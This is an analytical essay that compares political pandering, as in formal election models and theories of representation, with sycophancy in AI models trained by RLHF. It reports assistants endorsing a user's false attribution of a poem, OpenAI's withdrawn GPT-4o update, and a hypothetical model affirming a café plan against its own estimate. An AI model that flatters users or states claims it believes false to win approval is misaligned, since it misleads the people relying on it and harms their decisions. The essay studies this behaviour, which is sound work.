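# Responsiveness and pandering in politics and in AI models trained on human approval

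## How officials and AI models come to depend on approval

In the study of politics, an official is responsive when she changes what she does because of what the people she serves want or need. Pandering is a narrower term for choosing what is popular because it is popular, even when the official's own information indicates that it is against those people's interest. Political scientists and economists have long argued over how to distinguish the two, since elections are designed to make officials depend on approval. More recently, developers of AI language models have built a similar dependence into their products by training the models on people's judgements of the models' answers, which makes the kinds of answer people favour more common.

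Suppose a legislator has to vote on a tax cut that most of her constituents want. She has read the budget forecasts and thinks those constituents would lose more in services than they would save in taxes. The election is six months away, and the cut would not affect services for two or three years.

In the other case, a user pastes John Donne's poem "Song" into a chat with an AI assistant, attributes it to Sylvia Plath and asks for an analysis. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first checked that each assistant they tested could name the true poets of fifteen famous poems, then built 300 requests like this from them. The assistants could have corrected the user, but they frequently wrote about the wrong poet.

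The better-informed party in each case is also the one under judgement, and the people judging may reward the choice that serves them worse.

### What an election does to an official

Voters let representatives make decisions for them in the hope that the decisions will be better. The usual reasons, which the economists Maskin and Tirole give in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), are that a representative has more experience and information than the average citizen, and more incentive to acquire them. A lone citizen has almost no chance of changing policy, and so has little reason to study it. These advantages don't explain why a representative would use them for the public. Maskin and Tirole assume that an official has two motives. She wants to leave a legacy by doing something she considers great, and she values holding office for itself, perhaps for the perks or the influence.

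Elections give the public some control over officials in two ways. They discipline officials, because one whose aims differ from the public's may still act in the public interest to keep her job. They also select officials, because voters can replace one whose record suggests that her aims differ from theirs. Maskin and Tirole call an official *congruent* if she wants what voters would want if they were fully informed. Elections serve partly to keep congruent officials and remove the rest.

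Discipline and selection both depend on what voters can see. In the tax case, they see the vote years before they see its result. If they believe the cut is good for them, a legislator who votes against it seems not to share their aims. So a legislator who opposes the cut in order to serve them gives them a reason to remove her, while one who votes for it against her own forecasts looks congruent.

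Two old ideas of what a representative is for lead to different choices in the same vote. A *delegate* follows constituents' instructions, so she votes for the cut, though she may say in her speech that she thinks it a mistake. A *trustee* uses her own judgement of constituents' interests and votes against it. Constituents once commonly instructed their representatives. Maskin and Tirole note that deputies to the French Estates General received instructions, as did representatives in the American states before the Constitution of 1787. George Clymer, a member of the convention that wrote that constitution, took the trustee's side, saying that a representative's task was "to think for and not with his constituents". Maskin and Tirole agree with him, arguing that merely carrying out public opinion defeats the purpose of choosing people who can decide better than the public.

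Modern representatives are free to act as trustees, but they later have to face the voters, which pulls them some way back towards the delegate's role. A legislator who badly wants to keep her seat will follow opinion polls much as a delegate follows formal instructions.

### How RLHF trains a model on approval

Language models come to depend on approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure used late in training. A model that has only learned to predict web text continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. A model that has been through RLHF and related training gives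 Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used what became the standard training method for its 2022 model InstructGPT. It first trained the base model on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, so that the model would reply instead of rambling. The later steps make the model depend on approval.

The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Some interfaces also let the rater record how strongly they prefer it on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss. This method is popular because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so both can be wrong.

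**Fitting a reward model.** Nobody can rate every answer a model will produce in training, so developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to stand in for the raters. It is usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single number, a score $r$, for any answer to a given prompt. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

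$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the answer that corrects the user about Donne scores 2 and the answer that goes along with Plath scores 1, the formula gives the correction a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73, of winning the comparison. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters.

To fit the reward model, developers adjust it so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the raters' actual choices. For each comparison, they compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked the correction, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the rater picked the Plath version, the loss is about 1.31, and training changes the two scores much more, moving them towards each other.

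Over many ratings, the gap between two answers' scores settles near the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. The gap is about 1 if 73 raters in 100 prefer one answer, about 2.2 if 90 do, and zero if they split evenly. The scores reflect raters' preferences, so an answer's truth affects its score only as far as it affects those preferences.

**Training the model to score higher.** The developers now give the language model fresh prompts, let it produce answers, score them with the reward model, and change the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to run freely this goes wrong, because the reward model is only a proxy for what raters would say, and hard optimisation finds its errors. Lambert lists some of the symptoms, among them repeated text, sudden switches of language and readable mathematics with wildly wrong answers.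 Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' probabilities for answers differ, and is zero when they are identical. A smaller $\beta$ allows the model to move further from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to raise its score. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one.

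For illustration, suppose the starting model corrects the user about Donne 70% of the time and goes along with Plath 30% of the time. Suppose too that raters generally preferred the agreeable answer, so its score is one point higher. With $\beta = 5$, the share of agreeable answers rises only to 34%. With $\beta = 1$ it reaches 54%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it reaches 76%. The raters' preference is the same in all three runs, but the developers let the model follow it further each time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the same solution to work out when training increases agreement with users' false beliefs.

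Direct preference optimisation, a simpler method from 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The model still learns from which answer people preferred.

### Whose approval counts

"Human feedback" now covers several sources, some of them not human. They differ in who judges and in what the judge knows.

Paid raters are the original source of the approval that AI models are trained on. Developers hire them, mostly through data vendors, and give them long written instructions. Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten. A contract he considers small costs around $500,000 and delivers data weekly for about six weeks. He reports that leading companies still regard this data as a serious competitive advantage. Lambert considers it an open question whether raters apply the instructions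 or their own values. Raters also usually judge answers to questions they didn't ask. Sharma and colleagues, for example, had crowd-workers choose between answers that corrected a misconception and answers that endorsed it, in conversations where the workers had no stake.

Users rate answers to their own questions with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model added these ratings as an extra reward signal in training. The company withdrew the update within days for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the evidence warrants. Before that report, it had written in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI also looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage in small trials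 before it releases a model. Anthropic states that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports.

AI graders are language models that replace human raters. In Constitutional AI, an early form developed by Anthropic, a model picks whichever of two answers better fits a written principle. Since late 2024, developers have also widely used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for one particular prompt that a model checks one by one. An AI judgement costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preferences are noisy but not very biased, while AI preferences are consistent but pass systematic biases on to the model they train. He recommends that beginners start with AI feedback, and he expects larger operations to add people later. Some research suggests sending the hard cases to humans and the rest to AI graders.

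Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the newest models is not publicly known. Approval drives only part of the training. For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable results, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program tests whether the answer is right. The final stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, combined such checks with preference-based reward models. RLHF is now used mainly for style, tone and other matters without checkable answers, including much of the advice people ask for.

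### A provisional matching

Maskin and Tirole wrote about constitutions and Lambert about engineering, and neither draws the parallel. Setting the two procedures side by side suggests one all the same:

| In politics | In RLHF | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Rater | Judges, often knowing less than the party judged |
| Official | Model | Produces the choice under judgement |
| Policy | Answer | Is what the judge sees |
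| Election | Training update | Turns judgements into consequences |

The comparison in the last row is the loosest. An election keeps or removes an official, whereas an update changes the model itself, making some answers more likely. A closer counterpart to removal is the decision to release or withdraw a version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. The "rater" in the top row also covers people in different positions. A user who presses thumbs-up has to live with the advice, as a voter lives under a policy, but a paid rater does not.

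Some findings about elections assume little more than evaluators who judge before the results are known, and these have a fair chance of applying to the raters of AI models. Others assume that an official wants to stay in office and plans accordingly. Applying those to models requires evidence from models, because the resemblance between a ballot and a training update is not enough.

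## What responsiveness means and when it is legitimate

A legislator who votes for the tax cut to keep her seat can call her vote responsive, because the word is used loosely. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that some people would call pandering responsiveness, but the kind they defend is the discipline that elections impose on self-serving officials. Empirical political scientists mostly use the word for any positive link between opinion and policy, because they can measure opinion but find interests hard even to define. Gibbs and Shaver (2026), in *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation*, use it for governments pursuing policies that reflect citizens' interests and welfare. If the legislator's forecasts are right, her vote is responsive in the empirical sense but not in Gibbs and Shaver's.

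The broader definition, a change made because of what people want or need, covers both usages. It applies whether or not the change was good.

### Matching opinion, obeying it and responding to it

A policy is *congruent* with opinion if it matches what most people want at a given moment. Let $P^*$ be the amount of some policy that the typical voter wants, and $P$ the amount the government supplies. Researchers can compare the two across places or years by fitting a line:

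$$P = a + B\,P^* + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that affects policy. Perfect congruence requires $a = 0$, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. Responsiveness in the empirical sense requires only that $B$ be positive.

Suppose voters in four towns want their library to open for 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours a week, and the councils open it for 25, 30, 35 and 40. Then $a = 20$ and $B = 0.5$. Towns that want more hours get more, but only the last town gets the number it wants. A council that had opened its library for 20 hours a week since 1950, without ever consulting residents, would still be perfectly congruent in any year when residents wanted 20.

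A high rate of agreement doesn't show that officials are listening. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time on a set of laws that included some that opponents had challenged by referendum. Challenged laws are more likely than most to have gone against public opinion, so he treats the figure as a lower bound. Earlier studies he cites found that specific policies match majority opinion only about half the time, the same as chance on a yes-or-no question. Some legislators who voted with the majority may have changed their votes to suit the public, while others may have been elected because they already agreed with their voters.

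Obedience also differs from responsiveness, because it requires an instruction. A council that repairs a failing dam before any resident has heard of the problem is responding to a need without being told to. A legislator who amends a bill to meet her constituents' objections, then votes for it despite their continued protests, has also responded without obeying.

Officials can also fail to respond without meaning to defy anyone. An official who misreads the polls may cast the same vote as one who ignores them. Ryan (2026) introduced a debate on what responsiveness requires in *A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy*. One contribution, *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, lists the demands on representatives. They have to perceive the public's preferences correctly, and their incentives to act on those preferences have to outweigh competing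 incentives, including their own preferences. They also have to be able to act despite limited budgets and legal or political barriers.

### Burke's judgement and Pitkin's standard

The best-known argument against obedience comes from Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which he gave on 3 November 1774 after the city elected him to Parliament. The city's other new member had spoken in favour of binding instructions. Burke agreed that constituents' wishes should have great weight and that a representative should always put their interest before his own, but he would not give up his judgement. If government were a matter of will, he said, the voters' will should prevail. But he thought it was a matter of reason, and he objected that binding instructions let voters decide a question before it has been debated, when they may be three hundred miles from the people who hear the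 arguments.

Burke also told Bristol that its member belonged to Parliament and owed his vote to the whole nation, so he should not advance a local interest that conflicted with the general good. This claim is separate from the claim that a representative should use his own judgment, though Burke treated them as one. A Bristol merchant might happily let Burke judge what was good for Bristol and still feel cheated when he put the nation's interest ahead of the city's.

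Burke applied the idea of representing interests even to cities that elected no members of Parliament. Birmingham was one, but according to Great Thinkers' *The Concept of Representation*, he held that it had "virtual" representation through Bristol because both cities belonged to the trading interest. Only Bristol's voters could vote him out, and he went against their wishes often enough that he had no chance of winning in 1780. He may well have been right on the issues that lost him Bristol, but once he withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, he no longer had to convince its voters.

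The political theorist Hanna Pitkin looked for a standard that would let representatives use their own judgement while still answering to the people they represent. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967) she described representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". *Intra-government democracy and policy responsiveness to public opinion* (Bohmelt and Ezrow, 2026) still quotes this phrase as a defining feature of representation. The standard excludes the legislator who gives people a tax cut she expects to hurt them, because she isn't acting in their interest. It also excludes the benevolent guardian who looks after people but never has to answer to them, which was roughly Burke's position towards Birmingham.

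Pitkin accepted that these requirements can conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she wanted to protect the autonomy of both representatives and constituents. Representatives act on their own understanding of their constituents' interests, and constituents keep the power to authorise them and hold them to account. Representatives should not be constantly at odds with their constituents' wishes, and when they do go against those wishes, they owe an explanation in terms of the constituents' interests. In the tax case, a legislator who voted no could meet this standard by publishing the forecasts and defending them at public meetings, but not by keeping quiet about her vote.

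The weak point in Pitkin's account is that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she never adequately says how to find out what people's interests are. She falls back on judging representatives by the reasons they give for departing from constituents' preferences, and constituents can at least check those reasons.

Voters will judge an official at the next election, and they may have changed their minds by then. In *Rethinking Representation*, Mansbridge (2003) contrasted *promissory* and *anticipatory* representation. In the traditional, promissory form, an official makes promises at one election and voters check at the next whether she kept them. In the anticipatory form, she tries to please the voters she expects to face next time, so she may break a promise or defy today's polls and still be working for approval.

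Whether this serves people depends on how their opinions change before the next election. If newspapers report the budget forecasts and opponents challenge them, voters will be better judges of the tax cut by then than they are today. If the legislator spends those months hiding the cost, they may be worse judges. Mansbridge's criteria therefore concern the quality of deliberation across the political system, whereas the older criteria compared one official with the people who elected her. Even good deliberation may be too slow. In the tax case, the election comes well before the damage to services, so a legislator who perfectly predicts what the next voters will want might still vote for the cut.

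### Wishes, informed wishes and interests

Suppose the cut passes. Three years later the county closes two clinics, and most of the people who wanted the cut say they regret it.

If the legislator's duty was to respond to *expressed wishes*, she fulfilled it. This view of her duty has some merit, because people know things about their own lives that she doesn't, and an official who sets aside their wishes whenever she disagrees soon stops being accountable to anyone. But most of her constituents wanted the cut because they thought it would make them better off, and it didn't. Expressed wishes are a better guide when people want something for its own sake, such as a playground rather than a pond in a new park.

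An official could respond instead to *informed wishes*, meaning what people would want after reflection or with better information. Maskin and Tirole's idea of a congruent official relies on a version of this standard. By that standard, the legislator should have voted no, because people who had read the forecasts would have opposed the cut. But nobody can observe these wishes, so the official has to guess at them, and she will be tempted to guess that informed people would agree with her.

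Later regret is some evidence of what people would have wanted, but it isn't proof. If forecasters had predicted that the clinics would stay open and an unexpected recession had then closed them, voters would regret the cut just as much, but the legislator would have had no reason to vote differently. The legislator's vote should be compared with what voters would have wanted given the information available at the time.

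It also matters when voters are asked. Gibbs and Shaver recall that Ronald Reagan told the Oklahoma legislature in 1982 that his economic programme would work if people gave it time. Barack Obama, a week after signing his health care law in 2010, warned that it would not bring costs down overnight and would take about four years to implement. Voters who judged either policy in its first month would have judged it too early. But a politician with a useless policy can also ask for patience. In Gibbs and Shaver's model, incompetent politicians enact badly designed policies, especially late in their terms, because voters may blame the lack of results on bad luck.

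*Interests* become a separate standard when people are well informed and still choose what an official thinks is bad for them. Suppose a town offers to buy forty houses on a flood plain. The residents study the risk maps and insurance prices, question an engineer, and vote to stay. The mayor believes moving would be better for them. To act on that belief, she has to rank safety above their attachment to their homes, even though they understood the risk and ranked attachment higher. They may never regret staying, even after a flood. She has a stronger case for moving the children, who had no vote.

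When adults are deciding mainly about their own lives, their informed wishes are probably the best available guide to their interests. Anyone trying to work out those informed wishes usually has to start with the wishes people express.

### Three objections to following opinion

Responsiveness assumes that people have opinions steady enough to respond to. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) gave reason to doubt this. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse estimated from voting records that 90% of members of Congress would have been consistent. Ordinary people's party loyalties were far steadier than their views on policy.

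If everyone either held a fixed view or tossed a coin each time, six people in twenty would have to hold fixed views for thirteen to repeat their earlier answer. The other seven matches would come by chance from the fourteen people tossing coins. On that reading, an official who followed the poll would mostly be following coin tosses.

Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the vagueness was largely in the questions. People with stable attitudes give different answers if they can't tell exactly what the interviewer means. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, supported this by averaging many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. Averaging partly cancels the errors in single answers, which removes much of the apparent instability.

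Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, had a different explanation. They interviewed 457 people about three policies, one of them a guaranteed standard of living, and 360 of them again about a month later. Besides the usual questions, they asked people what came to mind. Almost everyone had something relevant to say, and across the two interviews about two-thirds gave at least one reason on each side of an issue. Zaller and Feldman concluded that people have a mix of partly conflicting concerns and may answer based on whichever one the question brings to mind. For example, the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild had earlier interviewed a man who thought the rich mostly undeserving but was also angry at "welfare cheats", and he couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes.

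Zaller and Feldman said their evidence on how people turn these concerns into answers was inconclusive. If they are broadly right, though, people do have something for officials to respond to, and a single poll is a poor way to find it. Random errors cancel out across a big electorate, but the effect of a question's wording doesn't, because everyone answers the same question. For example, large majorities of Americans favour spending less on "welfare" and more on "the poor". An official can ask the question in several ways, and let people hear opposing arguments before she asks.

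A second objection is that voters are bad judges of what officials do. Achen and Larry Bartels argued in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that citizens monitor officials too poorly to give them much reason to represent anybody. In their most famous example, voters punished a president for shark attacks. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall replied in 2018 that shark attacks have no effect on US presidential elections, and it is unclear whether droughts, floods or college football results have any. Other research finds that governing parties lose votes for extreme policies, which suggests that some information reaches voters.

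Still, people vote on the economy, the candidates and their party loyalties as well as on policy, so winning an election is weak evidence that voters approved of any particular decision. This is a reason not to treat approval as proof of good service, but a much weaker reason to trust officials to act without it. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in 2018 that American politicians often misjudge what their own constituents think, and an official who does so may also misjudge what constituents would think if they knew more.

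The third objection is that leaders partly create the opinion they claim to follow. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, called this "the dilemma of democratic competence". Research shows that people form coherent preferences with the help of messages from politicians and other elites competing for their own ends. If a legislator has spent a year telling her district that a tax cut will pay for itself, she can hardly cite the district's support as an independent reason to vote for it.

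Disch blames the expectation that opinion should exist before anyone tries to represent it. She sees representation as a process that mobilises people and helps form their preferences. She would judge its legitimacy by what she calls reflexivity, broadly whether the political system as a whole provokes objections and gives them a hearing. In *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (Democracy Paradox, 2022), an interviewer asked her where forming a constituency becomes manipulation. She answered that people often think of representation in terms of that opposition. She described the usual view as one in which a leader talks with people about something that already troubles them, though they may not quite be able to name it.

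Pitkin's standard still has something to apply to despite Disch's argument, because leaders don't invent the people they describe. *Constructivism and the logic of political representation* distinguishes acting for someone from portraying someone *as* something. A politician who portrays scattered renters as a tenants' movement may help to create the movement, but the renters already had leases and leaking roofs, and they can tell her she has them wrong. There is also evidence that people don't simply follow their leaders. In many policy areas, when a government does more, public demand for further action falls instead of rising.

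### Four tests

These arguments suggest four things to ask about any choice that people approve of:

1. **Whose interest does it serve?** The answer may include people who had no vote, and it may turn out to be the official's own.
2. **What did the official know when she made it?** If she honestly shared her voters' mistake, she was wrong, but she wasn't pandering.
3. **Would the people served approve once they knew the facts?** The fair standard is what she could have told them at the time, though later results help to show whether she judged well.
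4. **Was she open about any disagreement?** Voters can't question a judgement that she hides from them.

Pitkin and Mansbridge wrote about politics, so applying the tests to an AI model means extending their arguments. Suppose a user plans to put his savings into a café. He tells a model how excited he is and asks it to review his plan, which assumes the café will break even in its second month. When asked neutrally about a café of that size and rent, the same model estimates that breaking even would take more than a year. The neutral answer is the nearest equivalent to what an official knows. Sharma and colleagues established what assistants knew in a similar way, by checking that they knew who wrote the poems.

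If he wants a gentle tone, the model can adopt one. He knows best how he likes to hear things, and a gentle tone is consistent with the tests as long as the warning about the second month stays clear.

Adapting to his goals is mostly legitimate too, because it's his money and he may value running a café more than a safer return. The model can say once that the plan looks risky and then help him improve it. The first test matters more if he asks for a loan application that leaves out his debts, because the answer also affects the lender.

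The factual claim is different, since his excitement has no bearing on when the café will break even. If the model agrees to please him that it will happen in the second month, it contradicts its own neutral estimate and hides the disagreement, and he is unlikely to approve once he has lost his savings. But if he shows it a signed contract to cater for a nearby office, the model should revise its estimate, because the evidence has changed. A thumbs-up that afternoon would not show whether the model had changed its answer to please him or because of the contract.

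## Pandering in formal models of elections

Pandering means choosing the popular option against one's own information, so an observer can't identify it from an official's voting record alone. The observer also has to know what the official believed and why she acted against that belief.

Earl Warren's loyalty oath is one of the best-documented cases of pandering. Warren, the Republican governor of California, faced a hard fight for re-election in 1950 against James Roosevelt, who had made an issue of Communist infiltration. According to Snyder (2011), Warren proposed the Levering Act, which required all state employees to swear that they were not Communists, seven months after he had denounced a similar oath for the University of California's faculty. Polls showed that the public was frightened and favoured anti-Communist laws. The political scientist Kenneth Shotts cites Warren's later writings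 as proof that he knew the act was against the spirit of the First Amendment and unlikely to work. Those writings are weak evidence of what Warren believed in 1950 because they date from years afterwards. His denunciation of the faculty oath is better evidence because he made it at the time.

Theorists avoid this difficulty by stipulating what the official knows, then working out when she would benefit from pandering. Two models have shaped most of the later work. According to *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability* (Devdariani and Hirsch 2022), voters judge an official's expertise in the model by Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts (2001) and her preferences in the model by Maskin and Tirole.

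### When voters judge ability

Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's model has an incumbent, a challenger and a single voter who represents the electorate. The incumbent chooses between two policies, A and B. One of them is right for the voter, who gains 1 if the incumbent chooses it and 0 otherwise. Everyone initially believes that A is right with probability $p > 1/2$, so A is the popular policy.

The incumbent then gets a private signal about which policy is right. The signal is always correct if she is highly able and correct with probability $a$ if she is less able, where $p < a < 1$. She knows her own ability, but the voter knows only how likely she and the challenger are to be highly able. After seeing the policy, and perhaps its result, the voter chooses between the two candidates. The winner then makes a second, unrelated decision and follows her signal, because she faces no further election.

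The incumbent, like the voter, wants the right policy, but she values right decisions only when she makes them herself. So even a public-spirited official has a reason to pander, because giving the voter the wrong policy now may keep her in office to make a better decision later.

Take the legislator with the tax cut again. Passing the cut is policy A and rejecting it is policy B. Let $p$ be 0.6 and let her be less able, with signals that are correct 70% of the time. Her forecasts favour rejection. By Bayes' rule, the probability that rejection is right is

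$$P(B \mid \text{signal } B) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.28}{0.46} \approx 0.61$$

She has a 0.61 chance of being right if she follows her forecasts and a 0.39 chance if she goes against them, so following them is worth 0.22 to her now. In a second term she would be right with probability 0.7, so with a discount factor of 0.9, re-election is worth $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$.

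She would give up 0.22 to gain 0.63, but only if her vote decides the election. Suppose the voter can't learn the result in time. A highly able official always chooses correctly, so she chooses A 60% of the time. A less able official who follows her signals chooses A 54% of the time, because she sometimes chooses B by mistake. Choosing A is therefore slight evidence of high ability. If the voter first gave the incumbent an even chance of being highly able, that chance rises to about 0.53 after A and falls to about 0.47 after B.

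The incumbent has a reason to pander only if the race is close. If the challenger's chance of being highly able is 0.4, the incumbent wins whatever she does, and if it is 0.6, she loses whatever she does. In both cases she may as well follow her forecasts. If that chance is 0.5, she wins the election by choosing A and loses it by choosing B.

A less able official can't pander every time. If less able officials always chose A, only highly able ones would choose B, and a voter who understood this would re-elect anyone who chose B. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, less able officials pander some of the time. In an even race with these numbers, a less able official whose signal favours B chooses A about 13% of the time. At that rate, the voter learns nothing about ability from either choice and has no preference between the candidates. The official also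 has no preference between the policies if choosing A raises her chance of re-election by about 35 percentage points, which makes up for the 0.22 she loses.

Pandering also requires a signal that gives the official reason to doubt the popular policy but doesn't make her sure it is wrong. As the signal becomes more accurate, she gives up more by going against it, and with a prior of 0.6 and a discount of 0.9, pandering is no longer worthwhile once the signal is correct more than about 95% of the time. A highly able official never panders here, because she would give up a certain payoff of 1 today for at most 0.9 later. If an official's signal were correct only 55% of the time, A would still be more likely to be right after a signal for B, so choosing A would be the best use of her information rather than pandering.

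Pandering is less attractive when the voter might learn the policy's result before the election. Shotts and Scott Ashworth found that voters keep an official who chose the popular policy "unless he is proved wrong", but keep one who chose the unpopular policy only if he is proved right. Let $f$ be the probability that the voter learns the result in time. In the even race, the legislator keeps her seat with probability $1 - 0.61f$ if she passes the cut and $0.61f$ if she rejects it. The gap shrinks as $f$ rises, and above about $f = 0.54$ she does better to follow her forecasts.

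Shotts uses the term "true leadership" for a politician's choice of the better policy against public opinion, according to Stanford's business school, where he teaches. In this model, officials lead when doing so is unlikely to hurt their chances of reelection, either because their choice can't change the result or because events will probably prove them right before the election.

### Fake leadership

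An official may also choose an unpopular option even though her information favors the popular one, in the hope of looking able or independent. This is called fake leadership. In Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts' model, it tempts an incumbent who is behind when voters are more likely to learn the results of an unpopular policy than those of a popular one. She loses if she chooses the popular policy and voters never learn whether it was right, but she may survive if she chooses an unpopular one and it works.

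Suppose voters always learn whether the official's decision was right, but only if the official rejects the tax cut. The question is finely balanced, with $p = 0.52$, and a less able official's signals are correct only 55% of the time. Voters think the incumbent has a 50% chance of being highly able and the challenger a 55% chance.

The incumbent's signal favours the cut, so the cut is right with probability 0.57. Following the signal is worth 0.14 to her now. If she rejects the cut, she has a 0.43 chance of being proved right and keeping her seat. A second term is worth about 0.5, so that chance is worth 0.21. This is more than 0.14, which gives her a reason to reject a popular measure that she believes is good. In equilibrium she would do this about 15% of the time when her signal favours the cut. If less able officials did it every time, even a successful rejection would no longer impress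 the voter.

With the earlier numbers (a prior of 0.6 and signals that are correct 70% of the time), the gamble is never worth taking. A signal for the popular policy makes that policy 78% likely to be right, so an official who goes against it gives up 0.56 for a gamble worth only 0.14. Fake leadership requires an official with poor information and a question on which voters are almost undecided.

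The same scrutiny can make an incumbent with a comfortable lead pander. If voters check only the unpopular policy, passing the cut is the safe choice. In the earlier example, with a challenger who has a 0.4 chance of being highly able, the incumbent was certain to win when nobody could learn the result, so she had no reason to pander. Now rejecting the cut carries a 0.39 chance that voters prove her wrong and remove her. Avoiding that risk is worth about 0.25 to her, slightly more than the 0.22 she gives up by ignoring her forecasts. Devdariani and Hirsch find that voters who choose what to check do generally give more attention to unpopular policies.

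### When voters judge whether an official shares their aims

Maskin and Tirole assume that every official has perfect information, but voters are unsure whether she will use it in their interest. With probability $\pi \geq 1/2$, she is congruent, meaning that she wants what is right for voters. Otherwise she wants the opposite. The model again has two periods and two possible actions, and the popular action is right with probability $p$.

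Whether she panders depends on how much she wants to stay in office. Let $G$ be her satisfaction from taking the action she prefers, $R$ the value of holding office for its own sake, and $d$ her discount factor. Maskin and Tirole compare a second term with getting her way now:

$$\delta = \frac{d\,(G+R)}{G}$$

If $G$ is 1, $R$ is 1.5 and $d$ is 0.8, then $\delta$ is 2, so a second term is worth twice as much to her as choosing her preferred action today. She cares more about major decisions, such as whether to go to war. If choosing her preferred action in one of these is worth 4 to her, and she expects the next decision to be ordinary, $\delta$ falls to 0.5 and she would rather choose that action than stay in office.

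If voters can't learn an action's result before the election and $\delta$ is above 1, every official takes the popular action, whatever she knows or wants, and voters re-elect her for it. Maskin and Tirole call this full pandering. Since all officials act alike, voters learn nothing about their aims.

To explain why voters would remove an official who defied them, Maskin and Tirole add a few officials who care little about office and always do what they prefer. Only these officials take the unpopular action. With $p$ at 0.6 and $\pi$ at 0.7, an official who takes it has a 0.61 chance of being congruent, which is lower than a replacement's 0.7 chance.

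Voters gain 1 for each right decision, so their expected welfare over the two periods is between 0 and 2:

| Who decides | Expected welfare | $p=0.6$, $\pi=0.7$ | $p=0.8$, $\pi=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, directly | $2p$ | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| An official they can't remove | $2\pi$ | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| An elected official who panders | $p+\pi$ | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| An elected official who follows her own preference | $\pi[1+\pi+2p(1-\pi)]$ | 1.44 | 1.53 |

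An official who panders follows voters' judgement in the first period and her own in the second. Voters' welfare therefore always falls between what they would get from direct voting and from an official they can't remove, so one of those would serve them better unless $p$ and $\pi$ are equal. Pandering does help when the official is non-congruent. With $p$ at 0.6, it makes her right 60% of the time instead of never, but it also makes a congruent official right only 60% of the time instead of always. Voters lose overall because congruent officials are more common.

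When $\delta$ is below 1, officials do what they prefer, and the election helps voters select congruent ones. An official who takes the popular action has a 0.78 chance of being congruent, and one who takes the unpopular action has a 0.61 chance, so voters keep the first and replace the second. They sometimes remove a congruent official who was right to take the unpopular action, but over the two periods they do better than they would with an official they couldn't remove.

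Maskin and Tirole also show how a constitution could stop an ambitious official from pandering by fixing her chances of re-election in advance. It would remove her after the unpopular action and keep her with probability $1/\delta$ after the popular one, where $\delta$ is the value to her of a second term relative to getting her way now. If $\delta$ were 2, she would have a 50% chance of staying in office after the popular action. The chance of a second term would then be worth no more to her than getting her way now, so she would have no reason to pander. But voters would have to commit to re-electing her at random, and Maskin and Tirole doubt that they can.

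### When voters may learn the result in time

In the full pandering equilibrium, a congruent official who knows that the unpopular action is right has to weigh her reputation against the chance of vindication. That chance depends on $f$, the feedback probability, which Maskin and Tirole write as $q$. If she takes the popular action, she keeps her job unless voters find out that it was wrong, which is worth $\delta(1-f)$. If she takes the unpopular action, she gains 1 now and keeps her job only if voters find out that it was right, which is worth $1+\delta f$. She therefore panders when

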